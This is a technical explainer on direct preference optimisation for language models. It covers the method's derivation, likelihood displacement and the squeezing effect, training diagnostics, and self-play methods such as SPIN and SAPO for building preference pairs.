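# Variants of direct preference optimisation: filtered pairs, balanced losses, token-level credit and self-generated data

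## How direct preference optimisation works and what its variants change

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. For each prompt in the training data, a person or another model has marked one of two responses as better, and training makes the model favour that response more than it did before. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function that takes a few lines of code. Most of the many variants published since then change something that the original derivation fixes, so this section covers the derivation first.

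A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, which is called a policy and written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Because the products are tiny, calculations use their logarithms, which are sums of the tokens' log-probabilities.

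A pretrained model does not yet behave like an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that follows a question about the capital of France with more quiz questions instead of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to imitate given responses, but someone has to produce good responses, and the model sees no examples of what to avoid. Preference data is appealing in large part because people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write a good one.

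### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, the chosen one $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used contains 170,000 dialogues with an assistant, each ending in two alternative replies and a label for the one a person preferred. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for this kind of training now take their labels from a strong language model. In both cases, the label records which response was preferred but not by how much.

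To get from such labels to a score for each response, RLHF and DPO both rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

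With equal rewards, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 raises it to 73%, and a difference of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, and a later step of the derivation depends on this.

Because the model assigns each response a single score, it cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also treats disagreement among annotators as noise around one shared scale. The single-score assumption is a convenient approximation that often works, but some variants of DPO abandon it.

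The next step in RLHF is to fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. The DPO loss has the same form but replaces the reward with another quantity.

### Reward with a penalty for drift

Once RLHF has a reward model, it looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

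averaged over the prompts. The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model from which training starts. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The setting β fixes the exchange rate. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

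The penalty measures distance with KL divergence, which depends on direction. The objective above uses reverse KL, which averages the log of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's own samples and grows large when the policy produces text that the reference model would almost never produce. Forward KL averages the log of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ over the reference model's samples and grows large when the policy stops producing text that the reference model does produce.

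Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy puts 99% of its probability on the first. Reverse KL is then 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61. If the policy drops the second answer entirely, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while forward KL becomes infinite. RLHF uses reverse KL, so its penalty is fairly small for dropping answers and large for inventing new ones.

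### From the objective to the loss

The usual way to solve this problem is reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues solved it on paper instead. Both terms are averages over responses sampled from the policy, so they merge into one. Dividing by −β then turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{ref}} - \frac{r}{\beta}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right]$$

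Here $\pi$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $r$ are short for their values at the response $y$. The right-hand side is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. The obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Its sum is

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

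Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence from the policy to that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

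The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards responses with higher reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and the first has a reward 0.2 higher, the best policy makes the first 7.4 times as likely as the second at β = 0.1, but only 1.2 times as likely at β = 1.

As a recipe the formula is useless, because nobody can compute $Z(x)$. The sum runs over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows $10^{50}$ responses of ten tokens. The trick is to solve for the reward instead. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the logarithm of $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the best policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

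$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The intractable sum is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. The two responses of a preference pair share a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. On subtraction $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of two policies, with no reward model anywhere in it. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the ideal one, and fitting it by maximum likelihood just as one would fit a reward model, gives the DPO loss:

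$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_c) - \beta\,\rho_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

The average is over the pairs in the dataset. The log-ratio of a response, $\rho_\theta(y)$, is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The response's implicit reward is β times its log-ratio. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so the loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$.

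Requiring the reward to be a log-ratio does not limit the preferences or best policies it can represent. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of such equivalent rewards contains exactly one of log-ratio form, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability.

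The equivalence between DPO and RLHF applies only to the ideal solution, and it assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the data is rich enough to determine the rewards. Real training uses a finite set of pairs. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective covers every response the policy might produce, whereas the DPO loss includes only the responses in the dataset and doesn't directly measure how the probabilities of other responses change.

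### What one training step does

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters $\theta$ alter the loss fastest. For a single pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, w\,\nabla_\theta\big[\rho_\theta(y_c) - \rho_\theta(y_r)\big], \qquad w = \sigma(-\text{margin})$$

The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's part of each log-ratio can change. A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, scales the size of the step. When the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, with a margin of −2, the weight is 0.88. At a margin of 2, where the ranking is correct, the weight is 0.12, and it approaches zero as the margin grows, so training shifts towards the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive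 version without the weight can make the model degenerate.

"Wrong" here means wrong relative to the reference model. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight of 0.5, including pairs where the SFT model already gave the chosen response a far higher probability.

DPO also applies a single weight to the whole pair. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the same weight multiplies every token's contribution, whether the token is decisive or filler. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that in reasoning tasks, DPO therefore penalises the entire output even if a long chain of steps contains only one mistake.

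### A worked example

For example, with β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a preference pair might after some training have a log-ratio of −5 for the chosen response and −25 for the rejected one.

| | At the start | After some training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, chosen | 0 | −5 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | 0 | −25 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | −0.5 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −2.5 |
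| Margin | 0 | 2 |
| Implied probability that the chosen response wins | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.127 |
| Gradient weight | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The loss has dropped by more than four fifths, and the model now ranks the pair correctly with some confidence. But both log-ratios are negative, so both responses have become less likely than they were at the start. The chosen response has about one 150th of its original probability, though the change per token is much smaller. If each response is 200 tokens long, the chosen response's log-ratio of −5 makes each token about 2.5% less likely on average, and the rejected response's −25 makes each about 12% less likely.

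A pair with log-ratios of +10 and −10 would also have a margin of 2, and so the same loss and gradient weight. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, the chosen response's probability can rise or fall as the gap widens. Researchers call a fall likelihood displacement.

In the same example, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. At β = 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by 20 to give a margin of 2. At β = 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues chose for summarising forum posts, they need to differ by only 4, so the gradient for that pair fades before the policy has moved as far.

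For each pair, DPO needs four numbers, the log-probabilities of both responses under the model being trained and under the reference model. The reference model never changes, so an engineer can compute its log-probabilities once, before training, and store them. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory. Classic RLHF holds four models in memory at once, by Xiao and colleagues' count, and has to generate new responses throughout training.

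### Where a variant can intervene

The derivation leaves four things open to change. The first is the source of the responses, which can be an existing dataset, other models, or the policy itself, sampled afresh during training. The second is the choice of pairs, since some can be discarded and others can be selected from several responses. The third is the loss, which can replace $-\log\sigma$ with another function, treat the chosen and rejected responses separately, or omit the reference model. The fourth is the treatment of tokens, which plain DPO combines in an unweighted sum but a variant can weight unequally or constrain individually.

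*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts the literature by data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property, the last of which includes a bias towards long answers. The four places above follow more closely the order in which someone training a model has to make decisions. They are also largely independent, so a paper can filter its pairs and alter its loss at the same time, and then only a controlled comparison can show which change produced the result.

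### DPO in the training pipelines of 2025 and 2026

DPO took time to catch on. The first paper's evidence was encouraging but modest, and came from models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's output better than the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that people didn't find the right data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates, until about autumn 2023.

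DPO is now usually a middle stage of training. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical components of training after pretraining, with DPO normally following supervised fine-tuning. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their reasoning model in that order, finishing with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They saw gains at each stage and credit DPO with preparing the model for reinforcement learning. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar sequence at the chip maker AMD, but add a final step in which the model learns from several specialised teacher models.

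This order is common but not universal. *Thomson* (2026) skips the separate SFT stage, builds some imitation into the DPO objective instead, and uses the result as a warm start for reinforcement learning that takes little compute to produce. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, applies DPO after distillation from a teacher, in a single pass over about 18,000 pairs. It sets β to 5 and averages the log-ratio over tokens instead of summing it, which for a 50-token response is equivalent to a β of 0.1 with the summed version.

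DPO is less prominent among frontier models. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, an influential 2025 reasoning model, alternates fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning and has no DPO stage. Lambert, a co-author of Olmo 3, thinks that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

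## Why chosen responses can become less likely, and how to detect it

In the worked example above, a chosen response became about 150 times less likely while the loss and the margin both improved. This is called likelihood displacement, and it happens often in real training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Unintentional Unalignment*, defining it as a fall in both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses over a training run. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so if the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. How much this matters depends on which responses gain probability.

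### What the loss leaves open

The DPO loss rewards only the gap between the two log-ratios, which allows the chosen response to become less likely but does not explain why this is so common.

One explanation is that the policy's log-ratio, averaged over the reference model's own samples, equals minus the forward KL divergence, so it is never positive and turns negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. If the SFT stage trained on the chosen responses, the reference model's samples resemble them, and the average log-ratio of the chosen responses should turn negative as well. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument of this kind for the claim that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. "Inevitably" is too strong, because chosen responses that differ systematically from the reference model's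 usual output can gain probability at the expense of other responses, and in some experiments they do.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective than RLHF's, in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The best policy under this weaker objective cuts the probability of each response in the dataset to at most 37% (1/e) of its original value if some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it. This condition is very likely to hold when the dataset has two responses per prompt. The result describes ideal solutions and does not predict the course of a particular run, but it means that the loss itself does not keep the probabilities of unseen responses close to those under the reference model.

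### The squeezing effect

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A gradient step that lowers the probability of one token therefore changes the probabilities of the others. If the tokens have probabilities $p_i$ and the step has size $\eta$, the score of the rejected token $r$ falls by $\eta(1-p_r)$, and the score of every other token rises by $\eta p_i$, so the most likely of these other tokens gets the largest rise. The table shows the result for a vocabulary of four tokens and a step of size 1.

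| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but A gains nine. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, although neither was the target. Pushing down A instead raises the probabilities of B, C and D.

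Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and prove that it occurs in logistic regression, a much simpler model with the same softmax. It is worst when the distribution is already peaked and the rejected response is improbable. Both conditions are common in DPO, because pretrained models have peaked distributions and the pairs often come from other models or from people.

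DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If both responses were single tokens and training could adjust the scores directly, the side effects of the two pushes would cancel and the chosen token would always gain. But real responses diverge after a few words. From there on, the model predicts the rejected response's tokens in contexts that the chosen response never reaches, so the side effects no longer cancel. The model also uses the same parameters for every context, so a push in one context changes its predictions in others.

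Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen response, the rejected response and several variants, including rephrasings by ChatGPT. During DPO almost all of these became less likely, even rephrasings of the chosen response. The probability moved to tokens the model already rated most likely, whether or not anyone preferred them. The summed log-probability of the most likely token at each position along the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes over the data). This was a bigger rise than that of the chosen responses themselves during SFT, from −130 to −90. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing confidence in already likely tokens is why some models start repeating phrases after preference training. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*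 (2025) reports the same pattern for pairs of correct and incorrect programs.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the drop in the likelihood of chosen responses to the curvature of the loss. When updates make rejected responses less likely, the model's prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

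Ren and Sutherland's counterintuitive remedy was to run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected responses were no longer improbable when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of the ordinary pipeline in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. But the remedy may not stop displacement. When Mouiche and Bahi (2026) tried it on a 410-million-parameter model in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, the chosen responses lost 12.2 units of log-probability, compared with 11.9 under plain DPO. It did reduce the loss for unrelated responses, from 28 units to 20.

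Removing the part of the DPO update that makes rejected responses less likely could weaken generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the update into its chosen and rejected parts and finds signs that the rejected part may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

### Similar responses and the CHES score

The squeezing effect depends on how likely the rejected response is, whereas Razin and colleagues traced displacement to how similarly the model represents the chosen and rejected responses.

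In the simplest experiments, each model was trained on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and the responses were one token long. In every run, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the chosen token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 at some point in training. Training Llama-3-8B to favour "Yes" over "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were other forms of the same word, such as "yes" in lower case. Training OLMo-1B to favour "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The chosen response can therefore lose probability even when responses are short and no training examples conflict. Models that hadn't gone through an SFT stage behaved similarly, so that stage isn't necessary for the effect either.

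Chosen responses can become less likely because of how a model scores tokens. The score of a token $z$ is the inner product of its vector $W_z$ and the hidden embedding $h$, a vector that represents the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors share, which is mostly the words' negative meaning.

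Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, one for agreement and one for forcefulness. "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.5, 1). Training then moves $h$ in the direction (0.5, −1). Adding that vector to $h$ lowers the score of "Never" by 1.75 and that of "No" by 0.5, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. The score of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", as intended, but has fallen relative to that of "Yes".

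For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $S_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_c, S_r\rangle - \lVert S_c\rVert^2$$

The inner product $\langle S_c, S_r\rangle$ reflects how strongly pushing down the rejected response also pushes down the chosen one, and the squared length $\lVert S_c\rVert^2$ reflects how strongly pushing up the chosen response reinforces itself. A high score predicts displacement. The derivation simplifies by treating hidden embeddings as if training could set them freely and by replacing varying coefficients, mostly positive in practice, with ones.

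The score nevertheless predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a large preference dataset by CHES score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The changes in the likelihood of chosen responses followed the order of the groups' scores exactly, with the largest drop in the highest-scoring group and increases in the low-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, predicted almost nothing.

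### Harmless and harmful displacement

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, as in the shift from "Yes" to "yes", and catastrophic when they are much worse, as in the shift from "No" to "Yes". They think displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction-following, since DPO has improved many models despite it. A chosen answer is one of many acceptable wordings, so its exact text can become less likely without harm.

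One experiment studied safety training, where harm is easy to recognise. It used DPO to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt. A refusal was ranked above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training had no other goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

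For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the pairs were longer versions of "No" and "Never". Training made one refusal less likely in favour of another, and compliance became more likely. The pairs were on-policy, meaning the model had generated them itself. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that this should help, because on-policy rejected responses are less improbable and so cause less squeezing. Using on-policy pairs was not enough in the refusal experiment because the two responses were too alike.

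Razin and colleagues adjusted the CHES score for length, because the raw score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on those pairs raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised them more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals dropped again when more were kept. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that the discarded pairs may still contain useful comparisons, and propose learning from them without applying the DPO loss to them.

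### How long the fall lasts

Pipano and colleagues tracked individual chosen responses to see whether those that became less likely early in training recovered later. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on about 93,000 pairs of forum-post summaries, with β = 0.01 and LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three.

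That figure depends heavily on the setting. When they trained the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, 94% of the chosen responses that fell in the first epoch fell again in the second, but only 36% fell in all four. The two runs differ in both model and data, so it is unclear which accounts for the gap.

Summary quality also fell in the Llama run. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Ordinary overfitting from four passes over the same data could explain this drop instead of the decline in probability. But with a loss designed to resist displacement, the win rate stayed at about 51% throughout, which makes a connection between falling probability and falling quality more plausible.

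### Two assumptions that can fail

Displacement concerns how probabilities change during training. Two theoretical studies instead examine the target of training, and each finds that the equivalence of DPO and RLHF rests on an assumption that may not hold.

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) question the assumption that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot change the probability of each one independently. The true reward may therefore not correspond to any policy the model can express. In that case DPO is statistically misspecified, and it fits the closest reward that the model can express. Which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

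Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ. The probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the probability of A lowers that of B. At the start, θ is 0 and the average reward is 1. Suppose that β is 2 and nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. DPO then matches the reward difference between those two, which requires θ = 0.5. The probability of B, the best response, falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls to 0.88. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B instead, θ becomes −0.25 and the average reward rises to 1.09. Both datasets contain unlimited comparisons, all with accurate preferences. RLHF with an accurate reward model would not have lowered the average reward in either case.

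A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, and the general analysis applies when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference model. How much misspecification harms a model with billions of parameters has to be tested experimentally.

The assumption that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, consider unsafe is that the best policy under RLHF gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Write $\delta$ for the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $\Delta r$ for the difference between their true rewards. The formula for the best policy implies

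$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

With $\Delta r = 1$ and β = 0.1, training should raise $\delta$ by 10. If $\delta$ is −30 under the reference model, it is −20 under the best policy, which still makes the rejected response far more likely. The best policy makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one only when $\delta_{\text{ref}} > -\Delta r/\beta$, that is, when the reference model does not favour the rejected response too strongly.

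Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this condition holds for every pair. Their equations do not seem to support the "only if". The substitution that turns the RLHF objective into the DPO loss is valid whether $\delta$ is positive or negative, and with exact Bradley-Terry preferences both methods have a target of −20 in this example. Their result is better read as a warning about the target the two methods share. DPO measures progress from the reference model, so its gradient can become small while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. If $\delta$ starts at −100 and rises to −50, the margin at β = 0.1 is 5 and the gradient weight is below 1%. Length complicates the comparison, since a long response usually has a lower total log-probability than a short one regardless of quality.

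### What to log during a run

The loss and the margin can look excellent even when training is going badly. Mouiche and Bahi trained a 410-million-parameter model with plain DPO on a dialogue dataset and measured the change in log-probability for several kinds of response. The margin between chosen and rejected responses grew by 14.45, but only because chosen responses fell by 11.90 while rejected ones fell by 26.35. Unrelated responses fell by 27.55, and the model's most likely tokens rose by 5.85.

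The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses should be plotted as separate curves, preferably for held-out pairs as well as training pairs. In a healthy run, the rejected curve falls and the chosen curve rises, stays level or dips slightly. The bad pattern is that both curves fall and the chosen one is still falling after the first epoch. A fall may be harmless, so it helps to track where the probability goes. Two more log-probability curves can show this, a third for the most likely token at each position in the chosen response and a fourth for a fixed set of good responses outside the training data. If the third curve rises while the fourth falls, the model is concentrating probability on outputs that were already likely.

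The margin should rise on both training and held-out pairs and then level off. If it keeps climbing while the chosen curve falls, the growth comes entirely from suppressing the rejected responses. If it climbs on training pairs but stalls on held-out ones, the model is memorising. A bigger margin isn't necessarily better. When Mouiche and Bahi weakened the push on rejected responses that were already improbable, the margin grew by only about 8.5, but the chosen responses gained probability. Yang and colleagues' concern is a reason to also record the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability outright, ideally per token to reduce the effect of length.

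Measuring reverse KL divergence from the reference model requires fresh samples from the policy but, as Chen and colleagues point out, no preference labels. An engineer can estimate it by sampling answers to a fixed set of prompts every few hundred steps, scoring them under both models and averaging the log-ratios. The log-ratios of the dataset's responses can't be used instead. Some rise is normal because learning moves the policy away from the reference. The rise is a concern if it continues or speeds up after the quality of held-out answers has stopped improving. Reverse KL barely increases when the policy stops producing some of the reference model's answers, so a flat curve does not rule out squeezing.

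The most direct check for damage is accuracy on tasks outside the preference data, broken down by subject. When Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, its overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, rose from 25.4% to 27.1%. Mathematics improved from 11.8% to 16.5%, but biology fell from 55.9% to 52.4%, law from 27.3% to 23.6% and history from 38.1% to 32.6%. A sustained fall below the starting model in any one subject is a bad result, even if the average rises. For a chat model, the refusal rate on unsafe prompts should be plotted separately and measured from generated answers, because the log-probabilities of stored refusals do not show what the model would write instead.

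## Making preference pairs from a model's own outputs

Human-labelled preference pairs are expensive, and rejected responses that the model being trained would rarely write make squeezing worse. One remedy is to have that model write at least one response in each pair. The pairs then also include mistakes it actually makes. Each pair still needs a judgement of which response is better. The table lists the main procedures, starting with the one that needs the most outside help.

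| Chosen response | Rejected response | What decides which is better |
|---|---|---|
| A given good response | The model's own answer | The assumption that the given response is better |
| The model's highest-scoring sample | One of its low-scoring samples | A reward model |
| A stronger model's answer | A weaker model's answer | The assumption that the stronger model answers better |
| The sample the model rates highest | The sample it rates lowest | The model itself |

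Pairs that combine a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's may contain nothing the policy wrote, but they are just as easy to make and need no labels.

### Given responses against the model's own

The easiest source of good responses is the dataset from the SFT stage. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) paired each response in that dataset with the model's own answer to the same prompt, and always treated the dataset's response as the better one. Their method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), works in rounds. In each round, the current model answers every prompt, and a new model is trained by minimising the DPO loss on the resulting pairs, with the current model as the reference. The new model then generates the rejected responses for the next round.

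If training reached the exact minimum of the loss in every round, the policy $\pi_t$ would change according to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the dataset's responses come from. Responses that the model produces too rarely gain probability, and responses that it produces too often lose it. Suppose the data gives one of two answers 80% of the time and the model gives it 50% of the time. With β = 2, the model's share rises to 67%, 74% and 77% over three rounds. With β = 0.1, the same formula overshoots to more than 99.99% in the first round and swings back to almost zero in the second. Real training stops well short of the exact minimum, but the formula shows why Chen and colleagues advise raising β as the model approaches the data.

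The process stops only when the model's distribution matches the data, so the quality of the dataset limits how much the model can improve. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and 50,000 prompts, the average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and later rounds less. Further SFT on the same data added less than one point. After two rounds, SPIN had overtaken a model trained with DPO on 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. The experiment used no preference labels, but its chosen responses came from a dataset of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models, so it still relied on a stronger model.

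SPIN's assumption that the given response is better becomes less reliable as the model improves. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) that for some prompts the model's answer will be as good as the given one or better, and the implicit reward can then overfit to a meaningless or reversed comparison. SPIN also sets no limit on that reward. Their alternative penalises the squared reward with strength $c$, which keeps the ideal reward between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. They report consistent improvements over earlier self-play methods.

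### SAPO: regenerating part of a response

SPIN also has a practical drawback. It generates answers to the whole dataset before each round of training, so training has to wait, and the answers go out of date as the model changes. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization*, interleaved generation with training instead. Their method, SAPO, uses two devices from reinforcement learning, a slowly averaged copy of the model and a buffer of recent examples. It repeats the following loop:

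1. Draw a small batch of prompts with their given responses.
2. Cut each response at a random point into a beginning A, a middle B of 256 tokens and a remainder C.
3. Give the averaged copy the prompt and A, and let it write a new middle B′. The rejected response consists of A, B′ and C joined together, and the chosen response is the original.
4. Add the pair to a buffer that holds 2,000 pairs and discards the oldest ones first.
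5. Draw a batch of pairs from the buffer at random, favouring those that training has used least, and take one training step with the DPO loss.
6. After every second step, update the averaged copy.

The update in the last step is an exponential moving average of the parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

With α = 0.5, the value Yin and colleagues used, each update moves the copy halfway to the current policy. After six training steps, which include three updates, the old parameters make up only an eighth of the copy. The copy therefore smooths out sudden changes in the policy but lags only slightly behind it. The DPO version of SAPO also periodically replaces the reference model's parameters with the copy's.

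Replacing only the middle of a response directs training at that part. The beginning A is identical in both responses, so its log-ratio cancels out of the margin. The log-ratio of the remainder C does not cancel, because C follows different text in each response, and training also makes C less likely after B′. If B′ is as good as B but C no longer fits it, the model learns more from the poor fit than from any mistake in B′. Razin and colleagues' work on displacement is also a reason to monitor the likelihood of chosen responses in such pairs, since the two responses share most of their text.

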